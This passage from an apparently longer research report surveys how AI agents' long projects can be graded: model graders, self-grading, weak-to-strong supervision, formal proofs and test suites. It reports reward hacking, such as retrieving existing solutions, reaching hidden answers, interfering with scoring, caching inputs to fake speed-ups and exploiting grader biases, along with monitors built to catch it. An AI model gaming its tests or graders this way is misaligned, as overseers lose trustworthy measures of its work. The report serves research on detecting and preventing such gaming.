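A more elaborate method worked better. It trained the model to imitate the neutral stretches, and made approved ones more likely and rejected ones less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 59.8% of problems, against 54.2% with plain imitation, and on one of the company's own benchmarks, 28.1% against 14.8%. These differences come from the verdicts, since plain imitation used the same kind of records without them.

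So verdicts can add much more than 1.91 points. But the engineers supplied these verdicts, based on outside checks of code they wanted to use. The labelling model only had to recognise approval or annoyance in a reply, which is much easier than judging whether the code was good.

### Judging from the transcript

Unlike the repository graders, which could run the finished program, some graders have only a transcript of what the agent did. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of grading on 1,171 pairs of transcripts. Each pair shows two attempts at the same task involving software tools, and the grader must choose the better one. In some pairs, the worse attempt contains mistakes that an agent made naturally. In others, it is a good transcript with a small flaw added, such as a plan that ignores a change in the user's budget.

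The best grader, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% across seven categories, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 averaged 68.54% and did best at telling proper refusals of harmful requests from bad ones, with 84.80%. But on difficult planning tasks with several rounds of conversation, it scored only 45.82%, while Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 60.21%.

That category has only 73 pairs, and the reference answers came from panels of language models, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right where the panel was wrong. People checked a sample and mostly agreed with one another about which attempt was better. The graders date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result casts some doubt on a plan that makes each model a grader because it is better at doing the work.

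Grading accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several graders did worse than guessing. However, the graders had to read both transcripts at once, and no single transcript was longer than about 30,000 tokens. Transcripts averaged only about 6,500 tokens even in the longest category, so the results beyond 32,000 probably rest on few pairs. Accuracy declined more gradually for models that scored each transcript separately.

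A project of several weeks would produce a far longer record than any of these, since Oxford AIGI guessed that even an hour or two of work would take up a million tokens. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how accurate a grader would be at that length, but it is evidence against giving a model the whole record and asking for a grade. The Qwen Team succeeded with a prompt that told the grader to read less, which also supports Garg's point that a grader should search for what it needs.

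Wang and colleagues also describe recurring mistakes. Graders rewarded agents for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. They preferred attempts with unnecessary tool calls to short, direct answers, and treated an exact repetition of a failed command as a sensible recovery. A model in training could exploit these systematic errors, for instance by adding pointless tool calls to every project.

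### Finding the faulty step

A verdict on a whole project doesn't show where the model went wrong, so developers may want the grader to point to individual mistakes. For *Counsel* (2026), Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues had three experienced data scientists check 1,131 errors that model graders had flagged in customer-service and data-analysis work. For each flag, the data scientists decided whether the step contained an error and, if so, whether the grader had explained it correctly.

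| Grader | Flags | Real error at that step | Real error, correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B, no extended reasoning | 248 | 87% | 60% |

These percentages pool the paper's counts across both kinds of work. Its headline figures for the best grader are slightly higher, at about 88% and 65%. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more time to reason cut its false alarms from 187 to 68, which supports using extra compute for grading. Qwen3 had the best percentages, but a grader can look precise by flagging only the obvious cases, and Qwen3 found only 216 real errors, while GPT-OSS-120B at high effort found 362.

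At high effort, about a quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's flags pointed to a real error but gave a wrong or inadequate reason. This may not matter much if training uses only a score, but a model that learns from the written criticism could fix the wrong thing. For example, the search agent might learn to use more test questions when the problem was where the questions came from.

The study does not measure how many errors the graders missed, because the annotators checked only what the graders had flagged. Missed errors are the ones that let bad work into a training set. The graders also had to judge each step without seeing what happened afterwards, a disadvantage that a grader of finished work would not have.

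Pisupati and colleagues cite a finding that human annotators needed about two hours to go through an agent's transcript for a coding task that would take an experienced engineer about one. At that ratio, annotating the search project would take 240 hours. The earlier estimate allowed one working day for a verdict, which needs less detail than an annotation of every step, but one day may still be very optimistic.

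### Correcting the first mistake

A teacher model can also repair the step where a student first went wrong and let the student continue from there. *From Correction to Mastery* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version SCoRe. The main experiment used a teacher with 72 billion parameters (weights) and a student with 7 billion, on mathematics and fact-finding questions.

The student first imitates a small set of the teacher's solutions, then attempts new questions alone. When an answer is wrong, the teacher replaces the earliest faulty step and the student continues from there, with up to five corrections allowed. If the student reaches the right answer, its corrected attempt becomes training material. Later, during reinforcement learning, the student restarts just before an old mistake. It earns a large reward for the right final answer, or a smaller one for matching the teacher's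 correction or at least avoiding the original mistake.

This addresses a known weakness of imitation. A student that learns only from perfect solutions has never seen what to do after a mistake, so one error tends to cause more. Suppose a task has *H* steps and the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step in the situations that the teacher's solutions cover. The expected number of extra errors is then at most

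$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

If training can keep the error rate at ε in the situations the student itself creates, the limit falls to *H*ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit falls from 49.5 errors to 1. Both limits are worst cases, and the lower one assumes the corrections have worked. But the difference explains why a grader may help more on a long project by working from the student's own attempts than by supplying perfect examples.

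The student averaged 42.5 across eight benchmarks after pure imitation and 45.8 after training on corrected attempts. The full SCoRe method, which adds reinforcement learning, raised the average to 50.8, just below the teacher's 51.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which relied on final answers without the teacher's corrections, reached 48.4. SCoRe's lead over it was therefore 2.4 points, although it is given as 6.3 in the paper's text. The comparison is rough because most of the results for ordinary reinforcement learning come from another paper. Removing the rewards tied to the teacher's corrections lowered SCoRe's score by only 1.1 points.

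On a set of harder web-search tasks, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 30.5, while its 72-billion-parameter teacher scored 27.3. This is evidence that a student can outperform the teacher that corrects it, but the student came from a newer family of models, which may account for some of its lead.

The student had at most eight steps to reach an answer. The questions also had known answers, so an example was rejected if a bad correction led to a wrong answer. The search project would have no comparable check to show that the teacher had corrected the wrong step or left the misleading search log unchanged.

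### Grading the trained model's own attempts

Ye and Benton's setup is closer to what the plan requires. The weaker models learned from Opus's grades on their own attempts and had no solutions to copy, so the gains came from the grades. Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points on its safety plans, and the small model Qwen3-8B gained 39 on its short stories.

Judging only by Opus's own scores, a strong model's grades can train a weaker one without any imitation. The improvement did not continue indefinitely. After about 100,000 graded samples, further training made the outputs increasingly alike, and Ye and Benton stopped the training manually.

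They also tried to keep a weaker grader useful for longer. They stopped training at intervals, had Opus write new criticisms of the latest attempts, and trained the weaker grader on those criticisms. For the safety plans, this achieved the full improvement with about a tenth as many grades from Opus. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with as few as a twentieth as many.

The written criticism was important. Each update briefly brought a grader trained only on Opus's numerical scores back into line with Opus, but the grader became exploitable within 200 training steps. Revising the grader's prompt helped less than retraining it. For the stories, better prompts achieved at most 35% of the improvement from retraining, and later revisions to the general grading rubric added almost nothing.

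### Why the grader has to change too

These findings fit the argument in *The Verification Horizon* that the grader must improve along with the trained model. A grader that can tell bad work from decent work may be unable to tell decent work from excellent work, even if the model never exploits the grader's flaws. The Qwen Team compares its proposal to adversarial training, in which one network produces imitations, another learns to detect them, and each improves in response to the other.

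The team's monitor for cheating on coding tasks shows how this can work. In training, only 4.32% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72.34% of those passed the tests, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Without the monitor, reinforcement learning would therefore favour retrieving solutions. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model checked recent attempts for new ways of cheating, and the team added recurring ones to the list that the monitor penalised. The model trained with the monitor solved 60.53% of problems without triggering it, compared with 40.22% for a model trained without the monitor.

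Giving the grader a new source of evidence can also help. When graders judged web pages from only code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. When the grader operated the pages in a browser, code length stayed stable and the model did better on new tasks.

The team has not shown that this works for whole repositories over several rounds, because it used one fixed grader to select the repositories and trained Turbo on them only once. Its success against cheating also depended on using tests to determine whether the code worked, while the monitor checked for a narrower set of offences.

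In Ye and Benton's experiments, Opus supplied the new information used to update the grader, and it was stronger than both the grader and the trained model. Making the newly trained model, C, the next grader is a different kind of update, because C may share the habits that B's grading rewarded.

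## Who can grade the strongest model's own work?

Once C is the strongest model available, its three-week projects still need grades before a successor can learn from them. Two models in the chain could grade them. Developers could keep using B, the previous generation, although it is now weaker than C, or have C grade its own work with more compute, better tools or several attempts to compare.

### The previous generation as grader

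OpenAI researchers tested a small version of the first arrangement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels that weaker models had produced, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The labels contain mistakes, and the experiment shows how far the strong model copies them. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

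$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the same strong model's score when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On chess puzzles, the method worked reasonably well when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student, but stronger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

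Reward modelling is the task closest to the grading plan, because the student learns to grade by predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On this task, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak judge's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach with correct labels. If the weak judge were right 60% of the time and the student could reach 70% with correct labels, the student would end up at 61%. A model that learns to judge from B's verdicts may therefore judge much like B, even if it could do better.

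B would be much closer to C than GPT-2 was to GPT-4, which should help. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that better supervisors produce better students, and that students trained with an altered objective at least matched their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings. The models tested were from the GPT-2 series, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

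A student model can beat its supervisor because it already knows things the supervisor doesn't. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels draw out knowledge from the strong model's original training and add no new capability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looks at how much the two models' knowledge overlaps. A student with 60% accuracy might reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% if the two get different questions right.

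In the search project, C may already have learned that people stop asking questions that never get a useful answer. If B rewards careful measurement in general, C might start checking where its test questions come from, although B never identified the need for that check. But B also gives high marks to reports that rely on the search log. That mistake follows a simple rule, which C can learn as easily as the intended lesson.

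Reinforcement learning seems to depend on prior knowledge in the same way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers training with little data, noisy rewards, and rewards from the model's own outputs. Whether the training carried over to new problems depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand, including whether its written reasoning supported its answers. Some models quickly reached a high reward by memorising answers, yet their outputs stayed varied, which people usually take as a healthy sign. A more reliable warning was a reward that had levelled off while results on other tasks stayed flat, and more training rarely helped after that.

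There is also some evidence from agents. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), Llama3-8B learned interactive tasks from records of a weaker model's attempts and outperformed that model, recovering up to 39.4% of the ceiling set by expert records. But the grading plan needs the weaker model to supply grades rather than examples. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model decide when it needs the weak model's labels. If C can make that decision well, there is little reason not to have it do the grading itself.

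### Measuring what a grader adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, provide a way to compare B and C in the job. Write *J*(*G*) for the average true quality of the attempts that model *G* makes, and *J*(*G* | *V*) for the average quality of the attempts that are left after grader *V* has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(G, V) = J(G \mid V) - J(G)$$

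When *G* and *V* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's output improves if it uses its own verdicts to choose which attempts to keep. The definition also covers graders that weight attempts differently instead of discarding any.

The illustrative 80/20 grader from earlier has a gap of 33 points when the agent succeeds 30% of the time, but only 12 points when it succeeds 5% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap above one point, and its remaining mistakes will be hard to find. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for improvement.

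The gap roughly determines how much one round of training can improve a model. If the new model reproduces the quality of the filtered work to within an error ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε. It can also improve by more than that. In some of the experiments, models gained extra accuracy in the first round just by learning to write their answers in the required format.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen, Llama and Yi models, mainly on maths problems with known answers. Each model wrote 128 answers per question, and a model then scored them. The smallest models gained nothing from scoring their own answers. With some ways of asking for a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's original training.

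The gap grew when a stronger model graded the same author's work. It shrank when the same grader judged a stronger author's work, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a smaller model graded a larger one, its verdicts did not always improve the result.

So B's verdicts on C's work should be less reliable than its verdicts on A's, and less reliable than C's own. This favours C as the grader. B might still catch some mistakes that C misses, if the two tend to miss different ones, so developers could keep it as a second opinion. The evidence comes from short answers by 2024 models, which graded without tools. Those models also scored their own answers generously, most often giving them 10 out of 10.

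The gap also varies a lot with the kind of task. On trivia questions it was close to zero, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, it was very large for the biggest models and negligible for the others. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it judged correct added 17 points.

### Why self-grading runs down

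One general reason to doubt that a model can keep improving on its own verdicts is that self-training cannot create information that isn't already in the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this observation, but shows that self-training can make hidden knowledge easier to use. If a model recognises good answers more readily than it writes them, training on the answers it prefers makes it write them more often, which the paper calls sharpening. The simplest version, which trains on the best of several attempts, works only if the original model already produces good answers with reasonable probability. Reinforcement learning can partly avoid this requirement by exploring.

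An agent at work can draw on more outside information than this theory assumes. When C installs a search system and times it, or asks staff which questions they gave up on, it gets information that was in no model's weights. The remaining question is whether the grader recognises the value of that information.

In purely closed experiments, the gains end quickly. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, grading and training with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for all sizes. The models became more likely to answer a question correctly within a few attempts, but less likely to do so within many. This may be because a model fails to recognise answers that are correct but rare, so training removes them. In the search project, the rare answer is the attempt that collects new questions from staff.

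Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations. Let *U*ₛ be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and *U*ᵥ its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking, with lower values meaning greater ability. The difference *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ drives both of them down:

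$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta k\,(G - G_\infty)$$

Here α and β say how fast answering and checking respond, *k* is a constant, and *G*∞ is the part of the gap that never closes. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

so the gap shrinks exponentially, and progress slows with it. The total improvement in answering, over unlimited time, is

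$$\frac{G_0 - G_\infty}{1 - \beta/\alpha}$$

If checking never improves, β is zero and the model gains only as much as the initial gap. If checking improves half as fast as answering, the model gains twice the initial gap, and at nine tenths as fast, it gains ten times the initial gap. If checking improved exactly as fast as answering, the gap would stay the same size and progress would continue at a constant rate. The grading plan depends on something close to this, because it requires a model's judgement to improve along with its work. Sun and colleagues instead assume that answering improves faster, and the gap did narrow in their experiments.

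The exponential curve was a good fit for the uncertainty of small Phi and Llama models over ten rounds. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on the competition maths questions it was training on. But the equations describe the curve without explaining it, and uncertainty is an awkward measure of ability because a model can become more confident in wrong answers. In a comparison of three versions of a small Llama-style model, the one that had already been through reinforcement learning improved far more slowly than the one that had only basic training. This is also discouraging for the plan, because frontier models have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

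Outside answers can raise the limit if they are good enough. Answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on the competition questions from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%. On easier questions, where DeepSeek-V3 was barely better than the trained small model, accuracy fell slightly. Adding the outside answers early or late in training made little difference.

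### Ten attempts and a search for evidence

These results concern models that reread their answers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, give the model much more to work with, on tasks closer to real office work. The author and the grader are the same model with the same tools, and the grader sees no reference answers or marking criteria. The tasks come from five benchmarks and ask for things like legal memos, financial workbooks and code changes. The model makes ten attempts at each task, and the software then runs it again in three roles:

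1. A disagreement resolver finds claims on which the attempts differ, and looks for evidence that settles them.
2. A consensus challenger, which cannot see the resolver's notes, tests claims that all the attempts share and looks for requirements that they all missed.
3. An adjudicator starts afresh with both sets of findings, picks the best attempt, and lists corrections to it.

Suppose the task is to find a company's revenue in its final report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and one gives 120 million. The resolver finds that the lower figure comes from a draft. The challenger finds that all three attempts have the wrong currency, because the report is in euros. A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars, which has both the wrong figure and the wrong currency.

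The table shows the average score over the five benchmarks.

| Use of the ten attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Reading and scoring all attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Checking with tools, without the procedure above | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
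| VeriHarness, selection and revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |

A model can therefore grade the work of an equally strong model well enough to be useful. Opus 4.8 gained 4.1 points by selecting among its own attempts, and selection improved scores on every benchmark for both models. Perfect selection would have gained 13.5 points, so Opus 4.8 captured about 30% of the possible gain. It captured about 7% when it only read the attempts and scored them, as in the most basic version of the grading plan.

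The figure for perfect selection is probably somewhat too high, because it is based on whichever attempt the benchmark's grader scored highest, and some of those top scores will be grading errors. On one of the benchmarks, the official grader was also Opus 4.8, which could favour revisions by Opus, but leaving that benchmark out hardly changes the average gain from the full procedure.

#### When all the attempts agree

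The improvement came almost entirely from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks, selection raised the score by 6.1 points where Opus 4.8's attempts differed and by only 0.6 where they agreed. Even when all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. On the disputed points, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

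The consensus challenger looks for mistakes that all the attempts share. Selecting the best attempt can't fix these, because no attempt has the right answer, but revision can. On APEX-Agents, revision raised the score from 41.2 to 47.5, although part of that gain came from correcting points on which the attempts disagreed. The challenger never rejected a value that all the attempts had right. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, and the mistake came in a later step.

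For the search project, much depends on whether any attempt avoids the trap in the search log. If each attempt has a 5% chance of avoiding it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will. If one does, the resolver can investigate why one report shows 15% and the other nine show about 40%, and can compare both sets of questions with the complaints that started the project. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, all ten will probably share the flaw. The challenger would then have to think of it unprompted, and recomputing the results from the log would only confirm them.

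#### From better answers to training

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on these results. VeriHarness returns the chosen work and a record of its checks, but no score for each attempt, and they leave turning the record into a reward for future work. The method therefore currently suits imitation better than reinforcement learning. Developers could train a successor to produce in one attempt what Opus 4.8 produces with ten attempts and a round of checking. This would be a form of iterated distillation, with copies of the model in separate roles, much as in the 2018 scheme.

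Such training might also reduce the disagreement among a model's answers, which the selection depended on. A successor that has learned to give the selected answer will give differing answers less often, whether the selected one is right or wrong. This is a guess, because the experiment had no second generation, but it would fit the loss of variety that Song and colleagues observed.

Checking is fairly cheap. Selection with Opus 4.8 cost about $3.92 per task, and applying the corrections cost about three times as much. The paper's roughly 26,000 attempts cost more than $100,000, or about four dollars each, so the ten attempts at each task usually cost more than checking them. Attempts at three-week projects would cost far more, and developers would need many for each task.

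The procedure also depended on knowledge about what tends to go wrong. People wrote an initial library of 18 skills, which are short guides on matters such as how to tell which version of a document is authoritative. Without them, Opus 4.8 scored 53.8 instead of 56.1. The model could also write such guides itself, and after several rounds its own library did better than the human one on new tasks. But it learned from an outside check, the benchmark graders' item-by-item verdicts on its failures. One lesson was that recomputing an answer does not confirm it just because the result matches the other attempts. Without the verdicts, the model could not have detected that the matching results were wrong.

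### Can the grader stay ahead?

The best case that the loop can continue comes from mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and checks them. Its developers first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs. They also checked the verifier's criticisms, a step they call meta-verification, which greatly reduced the number of faults the verifier invented. They then rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

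As the proofs became harder to check, the developers spent more compute on verification to label them without human annotation, and used those labels to improve the verifier. In terms of the equations above, this is an attempt to keep β from falling. A thorough examination grades a new proof better than a single reading does, and training on the results of the examination can make the single reading better. The next round of thorough examinations then starts with a better verifier.

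With extra compute for each problem, the finished model reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results are strong evidence that self-checking can contribute to excellent work in a demanding field. They don't show that the labels were always right, because a model can learn a lot from imperfect ones. Proofs also suit this method unusually well, since everything a grader needs to find a fault is in the proof or in established mathematics. A report on the search project, by contrast, can be internally sound but based on the wrong questions.

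DeepSeekMath-V2 also trained its verifier to grade, which the basic grading plan does not do. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to the basic plan. A model received puzzles without answers and had to produce every solution, verdict and criticism itself. In each puzzle, every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Because each puzzle has one correct solution, Qi and colleagues could repeat the training with correct verdicts and measure how much improvement the model lost through its own grading mistakes. The last column gives the improvement with the model's own verdicts as a share of the improvement with correct ones.

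| Model and training | Before | Own verdicts | Correct verdicts | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
| Gemma 4B, easy puzzles, then harder ones | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |
| Gemma 12B, one round | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59% |
| Gemma 12B, with criticism and revision | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |

The last row supports the plan. A larger model that criticised and revised its answers did nearly as well without the answer key as with it, at least for a single round. The same approach did not help a 1B model, which often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. The 4B model also graded puzzle solutions more accurately after one round of training, which suggests that practice at solving improves judgement.

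Repeating the training helped less. The 4B model scored 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 after successive rounds of training on the easy puzzles. When the third round used correct verdicts instead of its own, the model scored about 53, so it could still learn much more than it had from its own verdicts. The difference was largest on puzzles harder than those it had trained on, and these harder puzzles matter most for a plan to extend time horizons.

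Training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but hardly changed how often it solved one at least once in 32 attempts. Qi and colleagues take this as support for sharpening, in which the model gets better at producing solutions it could already reach. Sharpening could still help agents a lot, since a model that succeeds at a three-week project once in 32 attempts is not much use. But the gains would stop once the model reliably did everything it could already do occasionally.

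The gains were also smaller on more open-ended material. When the 4B model trained on general reasoning problems, some of which had no checkable answer, it gained 1.6 points on one maths benchmark and 2.9 on another. Qi and colleagues suspect that its verdicts failed to separate sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though they could not rule out other causes.

The two studies are compatible. The Gemma models are small by current standards, had no tools, and weren't trained as graders, while DeepSeekMath-V2 had a purpose-built verifier and a lot of compute. Together, the studies suggest that a model can improve substantially using its own verdicts, but that sustaining the improvement takes deliberate work on the grader. Nobody has shown that this works for long, open-ended projects.

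### What a grader keeps without superior ability

When C grades an equally capable model, it loses the advantage of greater ability, and its remaining advantages vary in value. Extra compute helps more when the grader varies its checks than when it repeats them. Song and colleagues asked for verdicts in three different ways and kept only the answers that passed all three. For the largest Qwen-2 model, this gave a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single method.

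Tools still help when the grader is no stronger than the model it grades, provided the grader knows what to check with them. In the VeriHarness experiment, Opus 4.8 gained 2.0 points when it had tools but no set procedure, about half of what it gained with the procedure and the skills. Comparing attempts also works in this case, but only to the extent that the attempts differ. To rely on this, developers would have to keep their models' attempts varied, for instance by telling some agents to distrust the obvious source of data.

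The advantage of hindsight should remain too, although none of these experiments measures it separately. But the VeriHarness grader could read the full record of every attempt and still tended to stop checking where the attempts had stopped, so reading a record may also lead the grader to follow the author's approach.

Hidden reference information is the grader's only advantage that doesn't shrink as the author gets stronger. If the grader is given the outcome of the search project at another company, it can catch the mistake in C's report no matter how capable C is. But self-grading can't produce that information, because someone must first build the system and wait to see whether the complaints stop.

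## Which multi-week tasks can be graded without a stronger model?

Long tasks differ in how much evidence of quality they can provide beyond the judgement of other models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks kinds of evidence by strength. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and a model's opinion near the bottom. Most long tasks offer only some of these kinds of evidence.

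### Formal proof

A formal proof is an argument written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check that every step follows. The model that found the proof can write the formal version. Nobody has to be better at mathematics than C to grade C's theorem, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof.

The largest test so far is OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of open problems, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 main results came with a complete Lean proof. The other 200 or so rested on ordinary written arguments.

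Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two more relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. Other errors could spread the same way. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof about rational solutions to equations that depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

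A Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. This can be quick even when the proof is long. One result about the Riemann zeta function has a 199-page written proof, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements in the collection matched the intended theorems.

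The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the written proof did not correspond to the Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If so, the theorem holds, but the written proof still needs checking.

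Lean can't check whether a result is important or original either. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the October manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Experts told Scientific American that two results in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, used recent ideas without proper credit.

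Formal verification takes modest extra time. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. So developers can already get reliable grades for mathematical work beyond any available grader's ability, but few other long tasks end in a theorem.

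### Existing software to compare against

When an agent rebuilds a program that already works, the new version can be checked against the original. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is the best-documented case. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and Sumner works there, so his account is not independent.

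Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. On Linux they make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that none were skipped.

This showed that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases the tests covered. By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced. In one case, the model had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached this limit, which presumably none of the tests had done.

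Grading by comparison with the original can also count an improvement as a failure. One test required Bun to give an error on a settings file with 25,000 nested levels. The new version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. An agent rewarded only for matching the original has no incentive to improve on it.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of check in a benchmark of 20 tasks that would each take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, or roughly one to ten working weeks. In one task, an agent must write a tool that analyses Java code and gives the same answers as an established tool in 68,186 tests. No combination of model and agent software solved more than 30% of the tasks. Tests can therefore grade some projects that take as long as the search project, without a stronger model.

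Preparing the tasks is the expensive part. For each task, an engineer writes the instructions, the hidden tests and a reference solution. The organisers confirm that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. They also run trial attempts and have another agent look for ways to cheat.

Tests can also reject good work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites an earlier review of SWE-bench in which annotators flagged 61.1% of sampled tasks because their tests might fail valid solutions. In the paper's own benchmark, each instruction and its tests come from the same published source, such as a language specification, and the tests check only the program's external behaviour. Experts then look for requirements that the instructions don't mention, in two rounds of review.

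### Where the tests can be gamed

Long tasks give an agent more time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues found attempted reward hacking in 13.8% of 1,300 rollouts. A language model helped with the audit, so the figure depends partly on that model's judgement. They also cite a study in which the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, a sign of gaming, widened as programs grew.

The common shortcuts are finding the hidden answers, interfering with the scoring, and passing off existing software as new work. Zeng and colleagues rebuild the agent's program from source in a separate environment, where it can't reach the answers or the score. They also search the agent's files for copied software.

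Using several kinds of test makes any one shortcut less useful. Desai and colleagues classify MirrorCode, a set of 24 tasks in which agents build programs from scratch, as having only one kind of test and no specific defences against hacking. They are comparing it with their own benchmark and give no hacking rate for MirrorCode.

Even SWE-Marathon uses a model for some of its grading. Four of its tasks ask for a copy of a web product, such as a spreadsheet or chat service. Tests can't easily establish whether people would find the interface usable, so a model operates the product and grades its usability. The final score is the lower of the model's grade and the test result. An attractive interface therefore can't make up for failed tests, but the model can still misjudge usability.

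### A measurable target

Some projects aim to improve a number, such as a program's speed. In 18 of the 69 tasks in Multi-step SWE, agents make parts of an existing software library faster. The reward for a step is

$$r = c \times v$$

where *c* is 1 if the library's outputs are still correct and *v* is 1 if the speed-up is greater than the reference solution's. Otherwise each is 0. Without *c*, an agent could earn the reward by skipping the calculation.

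Even when both conditions hold, the measurement has to represent normal use. While testing their own defences, Zeng and colleagues found that storing answers to repeated inputs made one function appear 194 times faster, whereas the reference solution made it 38 times faster. They now change the inputs for each measurement.

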